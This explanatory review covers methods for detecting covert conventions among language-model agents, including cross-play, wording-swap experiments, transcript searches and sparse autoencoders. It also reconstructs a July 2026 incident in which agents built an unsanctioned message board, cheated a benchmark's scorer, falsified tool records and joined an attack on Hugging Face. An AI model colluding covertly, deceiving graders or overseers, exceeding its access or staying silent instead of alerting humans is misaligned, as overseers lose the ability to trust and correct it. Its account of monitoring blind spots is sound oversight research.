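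Cross-play tests for arbitrary conventions without requiring anyone to identify the signal. Researchers train several groups separately, then pair an agent from one group with an agent from another. If the pair scores well below what each agent achieves with its usual partners, the groups have probably settled on incompatible conventions.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together, to study Hanabi. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The paper's training method discourages arbitrary conventions, but agents could still form "secretive" ones, such as using any hint about colour to request a particular move. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports scores out of 25 for the three-player game. Agents trained with the older method scored 23.98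 with their usual partners and 17.36 with agents from other training runs. Agents trained to avoid conventions dropped only from 20.52 to 20.41.

Language models can disagree about conventions before they have interacted. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for Bob, who then guesses the animal. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for the cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean the dog. Each had reasoned that its own reading was the usual or natural one. Gemini coordinated well with copies of itself and badly with other models. A fall in score when an investigator pairs different models may therefore come from habits the models had from the start. Swapping agents between groups that run on the same model is a better way to find conventions that developed during a rollout.

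A high cross-play score doesn't rule out a code, because separate groups can arrive at the same one. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to write programs that play a cooperative cooking game with unfamiliar partners. On one layout, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 with themselves and 172 with programs from its other runs. For networks trained in the usual way, the score fell from 145 to −81. But when the researchers asked for the highest score with an identical partner, the more capable models produced programs with larger gaps between these two scores. The same models can evidently write programs that work with unfamiliar partners or programs that depend on specialised conventions.

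An investigator who swaps language-model agents between rollouts must move each agent's message history and notes with it. Copies of a model have the same trained parameters, so a convention formed during a rollout exists only in those records. The first few exchanges after a swap are the most informative, because the newcomer may learn the local convention quickly. Chirra and colleagues found that some of their programs detected a mismatch with a partner and switched to a new convention during play. A score can also fall because agents clash over who does which job, so the investigator still has to replace messages to find out whether a signal was responsible.

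### Translating a code

If a signal passes these tests, investigators can try to translate it. Nobody speaks both a network's code and English, so there are no paired sentences to learn from. *Translating Neuralese* (2017) therefore treats two messages as equivalent if they lead a listener to similar beliefs about the world. If investigators can't inspect the agents' beliefs, they could look for an English sentence that affects the receiver's actions in the same way as the coded message across many situations.

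An outsider can then test the translation. Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol with a Hanabi bot that follows a set of conventions popular among human players, and the average score was 7.4. When the model had a written description of the conventions while writing its programs, the average rose to 18.5, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores when paired with itself. An investigator could likewise describe a suspected code to a fresh copy of the model and see whether it then responds as the group's members do. This test is best done on messages that weren't used to derive the translation, since a wrong translation can still fit the examples it came from.

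### Ordinary words with a second meaning

Invented symbols have no meaning outside the game, so any effect they have on a receiver is interesting. Ordinary words are supposed to affect the receiver, so if agent B checks a change less thoroughly after agent A calls it small, the two may simply be working well together.

The phrase can even predict B's behaviour when B never reads it. Suppose half of A's changes are small. A writes "tidy-up" on 90% of the small ones and 10% of the large ones. B looks only at the size of the change, and skips the tests for 90% of the small ones and 10% of the large ones. The phrase and B's decision then agree 82% of the time, which amounts to 0.32 bits of mutual information. Among small changes alone it is zero, and the same holds among large ones. The useful quantity is therefore the conditional mutual information

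$$I(W;Y\mid C),$$

where $W$ is the choice of wording, $Y$ is the receiver's action and $C$ is everything the receiver could legitimately take into account. In practice no one can list all of $C$, and a missing item can look like a code.

An experiment avoids much of this difficulty. The investigator keeps the change the same, replaces "tidy-up" with "minor cleanup", and has B decide many times with each wording whether to run the tests. (Rewriting whole messages this way is also a defence against hidden content.) A difference in B's decisions is not enough to show that the phrase has a learned meaning, because models react to wording for many reasons. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT models became more likely to take the safe option when a light's settings were "red" and "blue" instead of "on" and "off", although the payoffs were identical. So the investigator repeats the swap with a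 fresh copy of B that has no history with A. Suppose B skips the tests 80% of the time after "tidy-up" and 30% after "minor cleanup", while the fresh copy skips them 35% and 30% of the time. The wording then changes B's rate by 50 percentage points and the fresh copy's by 5, so 45 of B's 50 points come from its history.

The fresh copy should be the same version of the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that models with the same starting point became less intelligible to each other after separate training runs on new reasoning tasks with automatically checked answers. Another version might therefore read "tidy-up" differently for reasons unrelated to A.

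Comparing B with a fresh copy can mislead in two ways. If all copies of the model share the second meaning, the fresh copy will react just as B does, and the comparison won't reveal it. Copies can share a meaning without any agreement, as they did with the wiki page titles in one experiment. B may also react differently because it has learned from its history that A's tidy-ups are reliably harmless, which is ordinary trust. To tell trust from collusion, the investigator has to check whether A also uses the phrase for changes that would have failed the tests.

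### What a stored transcript allows

These tests need different amounts of access to the original system.

| What the investigator has | Tests available |
|---|---|
| Stored transcript | Positive signalling; association between wording and the receiver's actions; topographic similarity |
| Also the exact prompts and the same model | Replacing one message and sampling the receiver's next action; repeating the swap on a fresh copy |
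| Also an environment that can restart from a saved state | Effects on later actions and final results; cross-play |

Many important effects appear only in a full replay. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the general method: delete or replace an event, rerun everything after it, and compare the final results. Lorè and colleagues found that when copies of the model Granite could exchange messages throughout a game, their rate of switching actions was 73.5 percentage points lower. In a shorter test, keeping the recorded history and removing only the latest message hardly changed the estimated rate, probably because the effect had built up over earlier rounds. An exact replay is impossible, however, if the agents used live websites that have since changed.

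Without replaying the run, an investigator can look for accidents in the record that resemble an experiment. For example, a message may have arrived late, so B reviewed a change before reading A's description of it. If B skips the tests just as often in those cases, B cannot be responding to the phrase.

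## Searching long transcripts for patterns nobody specified

The tests so far begin with a suspected signal, which an investigator facing a long rollout usually lacks. The search for one can go as follows:

1. Split the transcripts into comparable pieces and set some aside unread.
2. Extract candidates, such as rare strings, repeated formats, new uses of words and recurring sequences of actions.
3. Compare each candidate's rate with its rate in a reference set.
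4. Follow the unusual ones over time and from agent to agent.
5. Test those that still look interesting on the pieces set aside at the start.

### Splitting transcripts and extracting candidates

The size of the pieces a transcript is split into limits what a search can find. An odd file name is visible in a single tool call, but lenient reviewing is visible only across many reviews. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends short pieces when a language model does the reading, because models tend to miss things in the middle of a long input.

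To find coordination, the investigator also has to merge the agents' records in time order, so that one agent's request appears next to another's approval. Research on agent behaviour often avoids this step. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which draws on a corpus of 345,667 agent runs, excludes runs with several agents. *Transect* (2026), however, describes a tool for long evaluations that keeps any activity the original logs recorded from sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts.

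Each kind of candidate needs its own method of extraction:

| Candidate | How to extract it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Count every word and short phrase | "tidy-up" in review requests |
| Repeated format | Replace words and digits with placeholders and count the templates | Branch names that end in two digits |
| New use of a word | Compare the words around it in different periods or groups | "slow" for files that nobody should touch |
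| Recurring sequence | Give each kind of action a label and count ordered runs of labels across agents | A asks for review, B approves within a minute, A approves B's next change |

Most of this searching takes little compute. The method in *Taxi* (2026) sorts agents' steps into clusters using text-matching rules and embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It doesn't call a language model for each step. Searching for sequences of actions is harder because there are so many possible sequences. With 50 kinds of action, there are 6.25 million possible sequences of four.

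A keyword list cannot replace this kind of search, because it can miss even behavior that researchers know to look for. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in cybersecurity tests by matching "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found that models also refused in many other words. METR could use pattern rules on the July 2026 messages partly because its investigators already knew about the message board.

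### Comparing rates and following adoption

The best reference set comes from isolated copies of the same model doing the same work. Other groups of agents, or the first hours of the same rollout, are weaker alternatives. If the tasks differ, file names and technical terms from one project will fill the top of the list.

Raw ratios favour very rare strings. Suppose "tidy-up" appears in 30 of 1,000 review requests from the group and 3 of 1,000 from the reference set, a ratio of 10. A typo that appears once in the group and never in the reference set has an infinite ratio. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to every count, which gives ratios of 8.7 for "tidy-up" and 3 for the typo.

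A new word is weak evidence by itself. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that words constantly came into and fell out of use on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some new words spread widely. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 521 agents in over 80 Moltbook communities that used "crustafarian", a name for followers of a religion that agents had founded there.

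To see whether meanings settled as well, Lin and colleagues computed embeddings for each week's vocabulary, starting from the same model each time so that the weeks were comparable, and measured how far words moved from week to week. The average was 0.226 on Moltbook and 0.120 on Reddit, where the members are mostly people. Investigators looking for words with new uses should therefore compare a word's movement with that of other words in the same group. Moltbook words also moved more than usual after the researchers shuffled the texts between weeks, so part of the movement is noise.

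A phrase can also become more common without any agent changing how it writes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 Moltbook forums for about 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in 8. Long-term agents did not converge. Newcomers already wrote like the forum they joined, and agents that wrote like the rest of the forum stayed active longer. An investigator can check for this by tracking the phrase only among agents that were present throughout.

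### Confirming on unused data

Each comparison yields a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. If an investigator tests a million candidates and keeps those with p below 0.001, chance will supply about

$$1{,}000{,}000\times0.001=1{,}000$$

finds, even if the transcripts contain no real pattern. Suppose they also contain 20 real patterns, and all 20 pass. About 98% of the finds are then false. Reading them will not help much, because the search picked them out for looking unusual.

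Now the investigator uses the same threshold to test all 1,020 finds on the transcripts set aside at the start. About one false find will pass. Most of the real patterns should pass too, if they are strong and the new sample is large enough.

A stricter threshold is the alternative when there is too little data to set any aside. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of even one false find among a million candidates, p has to be below 0.00000005, and many weak but real patterns will fail. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false finds instead. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts all those up to the largest $k$ for which

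$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share. With a million candidates, $q=5\%$ and 20 accepted finds, the threshold is 0.000001, which is 20 times looser than Bonferroni's. Li and colleagues used this procedure to arrive at their 12 forums. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests about 10,000 text features at once and limits the chance of $k$ or more false finds, for a $k$ that the researcher chooses.

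All these calculations go wrong if the investigator treats dependent messages as independent. An agent that repeats a phrase 300 times has adopted it only once. The investigator should therefore count agents or rollouts instead of messages, and set aside whole rollouts for the final test. If there is only one rollout, a group of agents that had little contact with the rest is a reasonable substitute. Writing down the exact pattern before opening the held-out data also helps, because a vague description will match something in almost any transcript.

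### Language models that propose patterns

Counting words will miss patterns that agents phrase differently each time. A language model can often recognise them, but it cannot read a million messages at once, so several tools have a model propose patterns from a sample and then check them across all the transcripts.

*Gym-Anything* (2026) uses a simple version of this search. A model summarises each run, reads the summaries in shuffled batches, and names behaviours that recur. It then checks every run for each of 15 behaviours. One of these, abandoning a program's graphical interface for other tools, appeared in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones.

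*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two kinds of agent. "Scouts" read a sample of runs and suggest hypotheses, and each "investigator" tests one hypothesis against every run. Because those runs include the ones that suggested the hypothesis, this is a weaker check than testing on unused data. In the main experiment, experts read a report from one of several such systems and modified the software around an agent. With reports from Insights Generator, they raised the agent's score by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for the next-best system. A language-model judge also preferred its reports to those of four statistical methods in all 48 comparisons, but those methods used only 40 to 60 features that people had chosen in advance, so they were poorly suited to finding anything unexpected.

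Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, leave the judgement to a person and only decide what that person reads first. Their tool has a language model describe each tool call in two short lines without project names, turns the descriptions into embeddings, and places them on a two-dimensional map. At each point $p$ it computes

$$\Delta_g(p)=\hat f_g(p)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p),$$

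where $\hat f_g(p)$ is how densely the actions of group $g$ cluster there and $K$ is the number of groups. The reviewer starts where the difference is largest.

On the programming benchmark Commit0, this led the researchers to a problem nobody had reported. Some agents were copying the original solutions, which the benchmark had accidentally left within reach. After the maintainers fixed it, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, up to and including the first confirmed case of cheating:

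| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without the short descriptions | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full method is clearly better than random reading, but comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues warn that the method works less well if all groups misbehave equally often, and that it may miss something that happens in a single run.

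A more basic weakness of these tools is that they summarise transcripts first, which can erase a private code. "Small tidy-up in the parser" and "minor cleanup in the parser" should get the same summary, so any signal carried by the choice between them is lost. An investigator who suspects that kind of signal has to count words in the original transcripts.

General tools for reading transcripts are useful once there is something to look for. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* presents an open-source program that runs chosen checks over thousands of transcripts. Dubois and colleagues, who also use it, suggest including an "other" category when a model classifies transcripts, which can bring up cases nobody anticipated. They also recommend checking a sample of the unflagged transcripts. The research organisation Transluce has moved its tool Docent away from fixed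 searches. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, an AI agent now queries the whole collection and cites the runs behind each claim.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each word or piece of a word internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number usually contributes to many concepts, so the list is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the list $\mathbf x$ as a much longer list $\mathbf a$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs the original from it:

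$$\mathbf a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf x+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf a+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero entries, so each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs or an apologetic tone. Another language model labels each feature after seeing texts that activate it and texts that don't.

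An investigator can study a transcript through the activations of a different model from the one that wrote it. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) feed texts from any source to a "reader" model and record which of its features become active. This turns each text into a checklist of tens of thousands of properties, and an investigator can compare how often each one appears in different groups of texts. In their tests, comparing sets of texts this way cost between one eighth and half as much as having language models do the comparison, and it found larger differences.

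Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the features reveal odd combinations, which matters for detecting codes. Among 990 ordinary texts, they hid 10 with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules with slang. The features recovered these combinations. A language model asked to look for correlations found them in some orderings of the texts and missed them in others.

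A sparse autoencoder can only pick out features that the model reading the transcript has learned to represent. A code that agents invent during a rollout probably has no feature of its own, though familiar words used in an unusual way may activate an odd combination of features.

### The Diplomacy study

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared sparse autoencoders with language-model summaries on the same data. They trained a large Qwen model to play Full-Press Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of conquest in which players negotiate in writing. Two training runs produced 6,400 game records, and the model improved in only one run. They wanted to know how its behaviour changed, without deciding beforehand what to look for.

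For the autoencoder search, the researchers ran the records through a Gemma model in overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). They counted features only in the player's own output and kept those whose activity rose or fell over training. A language model labelled these features, discarded those it rated uninteresting, and grouped similar ones. For the other search, a model condensed each game from roughly 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then summarised the summaries for each stage of training. A stronger model proposed 14 hypotheses from the results.

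The summaries showed broad strategy, such as alliances against Germany, while the features picked up details of style that the summaries had mostly lost. For example, the player increasingly wrote like Napoleon, with royal titles, and issued more ultimatums.

Some features also exposed faults in the training. The player earned a small reward for each message, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both. In the run that failed to improve, the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. Features distinguished the two runs from the sixth training step, three steps before the rewards diverged.

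To test a hypothesis, the researchers showed language-model judges two short excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and asked which came later. A hypothesis passed if knowing it made the judges significantly more accurate. Three developers of the game environment also rated whether each hypothesis was worth exploring, and 32 volunteers tried the excerpt-ordering task.

| Source of hypotheses | Passed with model judges | Developers' helpfulness rating (0 to 1) | Improved volunteers' accuracy |
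|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 | 0.85 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 0.63 | not tested |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 0.90 | 1 of 6 |

The developers liked the summaries best, but the summaries helped least with the excerpts. The test's design partly explains this. A 250-token excerpt can show a royal title but rarely a change in alliances, and the researchers chose one excerpt of each pair from places where the behaviour in question occurred. The volunteers gave only about 15 answers per hypothesis, so the individual results are rough. Still, 10 of the 18 hypotheses they tried made them less accurate, so a plausible description of a pattern may not help someone recognise it.

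Yan and colleagues also added ten of the hypotheses to an untrained model's instructions, and its average score rose by 14.2%. They report p = 0.006 for this difference and describe 10 games with the hypotheses and 10 without. With that many games, their averages and spreads give p of about 0.05; the reported value fits 20 games in each group. The study also had only one successful training run, so its results don't show which patterns would appear in another.

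Anyone who adapts this method to look for covert signals should change the filter, because formatting and punctuation are natural places for a code. The labelling model gave its lowest interest rating to features that captured nothing else, and the researchers dropped low-rated features.

### Convergence without a code

Another method is to look for agents that come to write alike. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, simulated 7,500 discussions with over 125,000 utterances. In each discussion, two, three or five different language models read an online comment, and each model proposed a short label for the comment's theme. They then revised their labels for one to five rounds while reading one-sentence summaries of what the others had written.

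The researchers measured convergence in several ways:

- *ROUGE* counts the words and phrases that two labels share.
- *Code stability* is the share of labels that a model leaves unchanged from one round to the next.
- *Self-consistency* compares the weighted word counts of a model's successive labels.
- *Cosine similarity* between embeddings shows whether labels are close in meaning.
- *Intrinsic dimension* estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in, from each label's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

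Shared wording generally increased over the rounds. In groups of five, intrinsic dimension fell from 7.66 to 0.42, while in pairs it barely changed, from 13.55 to 13.11. In one discussion, the models began with labels such as "Misguided Compassion" and "Criticizing Enabling Culture", and all ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". A search for rare strings that spread between agents would quickly find such an odd phrase.

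But the label is not a private code, since anyone who reads English can understand it, and the models had been asked to refine their answers in light of the discussion. The measures do not show that the label carried information an observer could not see, or that any model acted on such information. Parfenova and colleagues describe this case as a loss of nuance.

Complete convergence would make a code impossible, because a label that never varies carries no information. An investigator can therefore use convergence to find phrases worth testing, but should then look at when an agent departs from the usual phrase and what the other agents do next. Group averages can also miss a code, since two agents may share one while the group's language becomes more varied.

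## How investigators reconstructed the agents' message board of July 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers chose the agents, the tasks and the channels. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI built a message board that nobody had planned, and investigators had to work out afterwards what the messages meant and which agents had acted on them. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on this work. Their report appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

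The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given weakness in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them from July 7 onwards, each meant to work alone. Many had tasks that probably can't be solved in the intended way. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

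All the agents fetched software packages from a shared internal store called Artifactory. One agent with an impossible task noticed traces of the others there. On the evening of July 8, it created a folder whose name was a message asking them for help. An agent that came across the folder wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the others ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

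METR concluded that the attacking agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored their work. The agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts to check for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, but the belief gave the agents a reason to falsify the records that investigators later relied on.

### Earlier boards

Agents at OpenAI had been leaving each other notes since May. On May 12, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. After heavy agent traffic brought Artifactory down, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on July 6, which erased the messages. The July board appeared two days later.

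OpenAI trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it thinks they generalised from this to improvised channels when the tool was missing. Training then sometimes rewarded them for using those channels. The research model behind most of the July activity had been trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board.

Copies of this model therefore probably already had the habit of looking for other agents in shared storage. The forms that messages took in July are more likely to be new conventions, because the agents started with an empty board. Some of these forms may still have come from the model's training, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

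OpenAI's staff had also seen a message board before the attack, on June 27, when a security alert led them to an ExploitGym run whose agents had improvised one in Artifactory. They advised that the run need not stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this period among several missed chances to act. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware in early July of the board or the significance of the agents' communication.

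### From "zz" to signed messages

Messages on the July board began with "zz". METR believes this is because the agents' usual tool for reading the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. The founding agent may have got the idea from an item called "zzhacked" that it saw in the store. A prefix with a practical purpose is less arbitrary than a pure code, but "zz" still counts as a convention because "zy" would also have worked if everyone had used it.

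The "zz" prefix also helped the investigators. Of the roughly 20 million entries in that part of the store, 1.2 million began with it. METR and an OpenAI researcher examined the rest and found no sign of deliberate communication, although most seemed related to cheating.

Agents named themselves after their tasks. The founder called itself PHASEONE10841, and when a second agent arrived with the same task, it chose a different ending so that others could tell them apart. Messages opened with a label for their type, such as `zzASK`, `zzOFFER` or `zzIDEA`. A question often ended with the label its answer should carry, as when an agent called V8REG ended one with `REPLY_zzANSWER_V8REG`. Many messages also contained "OS" followed by four digits. The digits seem to give the time of day, since the announcement of a mailbox created at 21:13 contains `OS2113`.

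METR doubted that each handle referred to one consistent agent until it could trace messages to their authors. For two visits it also thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of some project, when agents were using it as shorthand for a colleague's name.

From July 9, agents also sent files. They turned each file into text and split it across hundreds or thousands of entries. These pieces make up 87% of all the "zz" entries. The agents never settled on one way of numbering the pieces, so METR needed several rules to recognise them. In the whole record, through July 19, METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489.

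| Convention | Earliest date given by METR | Use up to July 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed to a particular agent | July 8 | 24,778 messages |
| Files split into pieces | July 9 | 5,161 files |
| Mailboxes | July 9, 21:13 UTC | 19,504 messages |
| HOLD, VETO, task claims and similar | not given | 3,810 messages |
| Signed messages | July 13, 07:33 UTC | 429 messages |

Signing was the last convention to appear. On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted reaction. An agent called CDA23 then published a cryptographic key and began to sign its messages, so that others could check that they all came from the same source. Another 18 agents published keys within two hours and twenty minutes. CDA23 sent 90 of the 429 signed messages, and three agents signed only one each.

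The count of signed messages is unusually reliable because METR had each signature tested against the published keys. It is weaker evidence of how much agents relied on signatures. METR found some agents that verified them and at least one that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Following the mailbox

METR traced the history of the mailbox more fully than that of any other convention. A mailbox was a folder where others could leave messages for one agent instead of adding them to the main list.

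1. At 21:13 on July 9, an agent called AIC71C created `zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET` and announced it, complaining that the main list had grown to 14 megabytes. Nobody ever posted there.
2. About five hours later, the agent 23619E ran into the same problem. It created `zzINBOX23619E` and asked others to put their replies inside. Its reasoning acknowledged that this was not the existing practice and considered introducing a new one.
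3. A few minutes after that, 23619E tried to write to the inbox of 23619B, which had the same task. No such inbox existed yet, so it sent an ordinary message.
4. About five hours later, 23619B posted in 23619E's inbox. It later created its own.
5. Around eight hours after 23619E's invention, `zzINBOX_H3BLOSC` appeared. Seven minutes later, another agent inspected it, reasoned that it would follow this new convention, and created `zzINBOX_CURR25167X`. That inbox eventually held 124 entries.

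Investigators need the agents' reasoning to tell whether the agents invented their mailboxes separately or copied the idea. An investigator who had only the board would see three mailboxes within about thirteen hours and would probably conclude that the idea had spread from the first. The change from "MAILBOX" to "INBOX" hints at a separate invention, but an agent could also have copied the idea and renamed it. METR had the reasoning, but the public has it only in paraphrase because OpenAI allowed METR to publish just thirty verbatim reasoning excerpts.

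The evidence that mailboxes spread by copying is weaker than the total of 19,504 messages might suggest. The earliest clear case METR found is the copying in step 5. Every agent faced the same overcrowded list, so more of them may have thought of mailboxes independently. METR might have been able to use its database of who wrote and read many of the messages to check whether agents that had seen a mailbox were quicker to create one, but it reports no such comparison. It also couldn't run isolated copies of the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

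### HOLD and VETO

Words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" helped agents manage shared files and services. In at least some cases, these words pass the test of listening, because agents changed their plans after reading them and explained why.

In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a backup but hesitated to use it, asking itself "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked up how a teammate had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded the backup. When B returned, it thanked D and held off writing.

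In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

These rules sometimes failed. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, took the silence as permission and went ahead. Another issued a HOLD on a shared resource and found that someone had changed it anyway. METR judged that agents followed the rules reasonably in many cases, but it does not report how often.

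### Choosing the transcripts

The investigators' first problem was working out which transcripts they needed. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80, then about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, so the set favoured agents that had done something already known to be suspicious.

METR used the board to test whether its set of roughly 285 transcripts was complete. It drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could find the authors of only three. OpenAI searched more closely and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those to their authors. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, the set held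 roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that contained the board's location followed by "zz". These 1,196 transcripts, together with the earlier set, brought the total to about 1,300. METR drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them. It found the likely author of six more but not the action, and could not trace the last one.

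METR concludes that agents in the larger set wrote well over 95% of the board's messages. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%, so "well over" is slightly optimistic, but the improvement from 30% is not in doubt. Such a check requires two separate records of the same events. From the transcripts alone, METR could not have known how much was missing.

After the second visit, METR knew what kinds of messages there were and roughly when each convention had appeared, but it was still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. The extra transcripts changed the numbers and often let METR see who wrote a message, who read it and what the reader did next.

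This showed the role of the second PHASEONE agent, which had taken over the founder's notes and organised several large projects to deceive the benchmark's scorer. It sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. METR also first learned of the falsified tool records from the larger set.

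### Dating, sorting and reading the messages

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen a timestamp, for instance in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, it hid about 139,000 of the known times one at a time and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

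Known times tend to cluster, so this test is weak evidence about stretches that have none. The worst prediction was about nine hours off, and an error of even a few hours can make an agent that copied a convention appear to have invented it. Early on, METR's search dated one falsified tool record to before the board existed, which METR now considers a mistake.

METR first sorted the entries with pattern rules that matched openings such as `zzASK` or `zzHOLD`, which assigned about 93% of them to a content type. The rules varied in precision. The rule for addressed messages was strict, so the table's count of 24,778 is probably too low. METR expects most of the 351 matches for one kind of automatic report to be false, because agents often triggered these reports by accident and the text looked the same either way.

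To find behaviour that searches for fixed phrases would miss, METR ran twelve classifier sweeps over the full set of transcripts. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in portions, listed entries that showed one kind of behaviour, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Analysis agents, also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the top-rated entries and random samples of the rest and wrote up what they found. The figure of about 700 attackers came from one of these sweeps. Another found between three and six real cases of agents that thought of alerting a human, but none of them did so.

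A sweep could easily miss behaviour just outside its scope. An earlier sweep for deception missed the falsified tool records. METR discovered them in follow-up analysis and then wrote a new sweep for tampering. A sweep for deleted messages also found a way of communicating that the sweep for alternative channels had missed.

METR also asked an agent to search all its transcripts for anything interesting. Many of the agent's claims did not hold up, but it found some real conflicts between agents.

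The sweeps most relevant to coordination covered joint projects and team structures, but METR had too little time to read much of their output. Its account of coordination therefore relies more on other analyses and individual stories than a reader might assume from the list of sweeps.

Messages were hard to understand in isolation, so METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol pick out the most important messages that agents wrote and read in each portion of a transcript. It matched writers with readers and scored each message by how much the reader changed its behaviour in response. This score resembles the causal influence of communication, but a model judged the influence from the text, and nobody tested it by replacing a message and running the agent again. The database holds about 110,000 messages, more than agents posted, partly because it includes failed attempts.

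### Missing and falsified records

Most of the transcripts are missing some activity. When the system reset an agent's container, the enclosed environment it worked in, the agent's recent history could disappear from both the transcript and its own memory, but its messages stayed on the board. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from an agent whose reasoning mentioned seeing posts it didn't remember writing. Other transcripts end early. METR thinks it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

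OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory took place in the part METR examined. METR has the same understanding but did not check carefully. Some agents also exchanged files on outside services. The copy of the board dates from July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the store. METR never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message, but it can't rule out that some did.

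At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain tool records that agents deliberately falsified, so those records do not show what the computer really did. The true number is probably higher, since the search missed at least one case that METR knew about. All the cases METR found were small and fairly obvious tests, meant to fool an imagined grader, not human readers. Larger and subtler falsification might leave no trace, but METR would then expect to see some attempts of intermediate size, and it found none.

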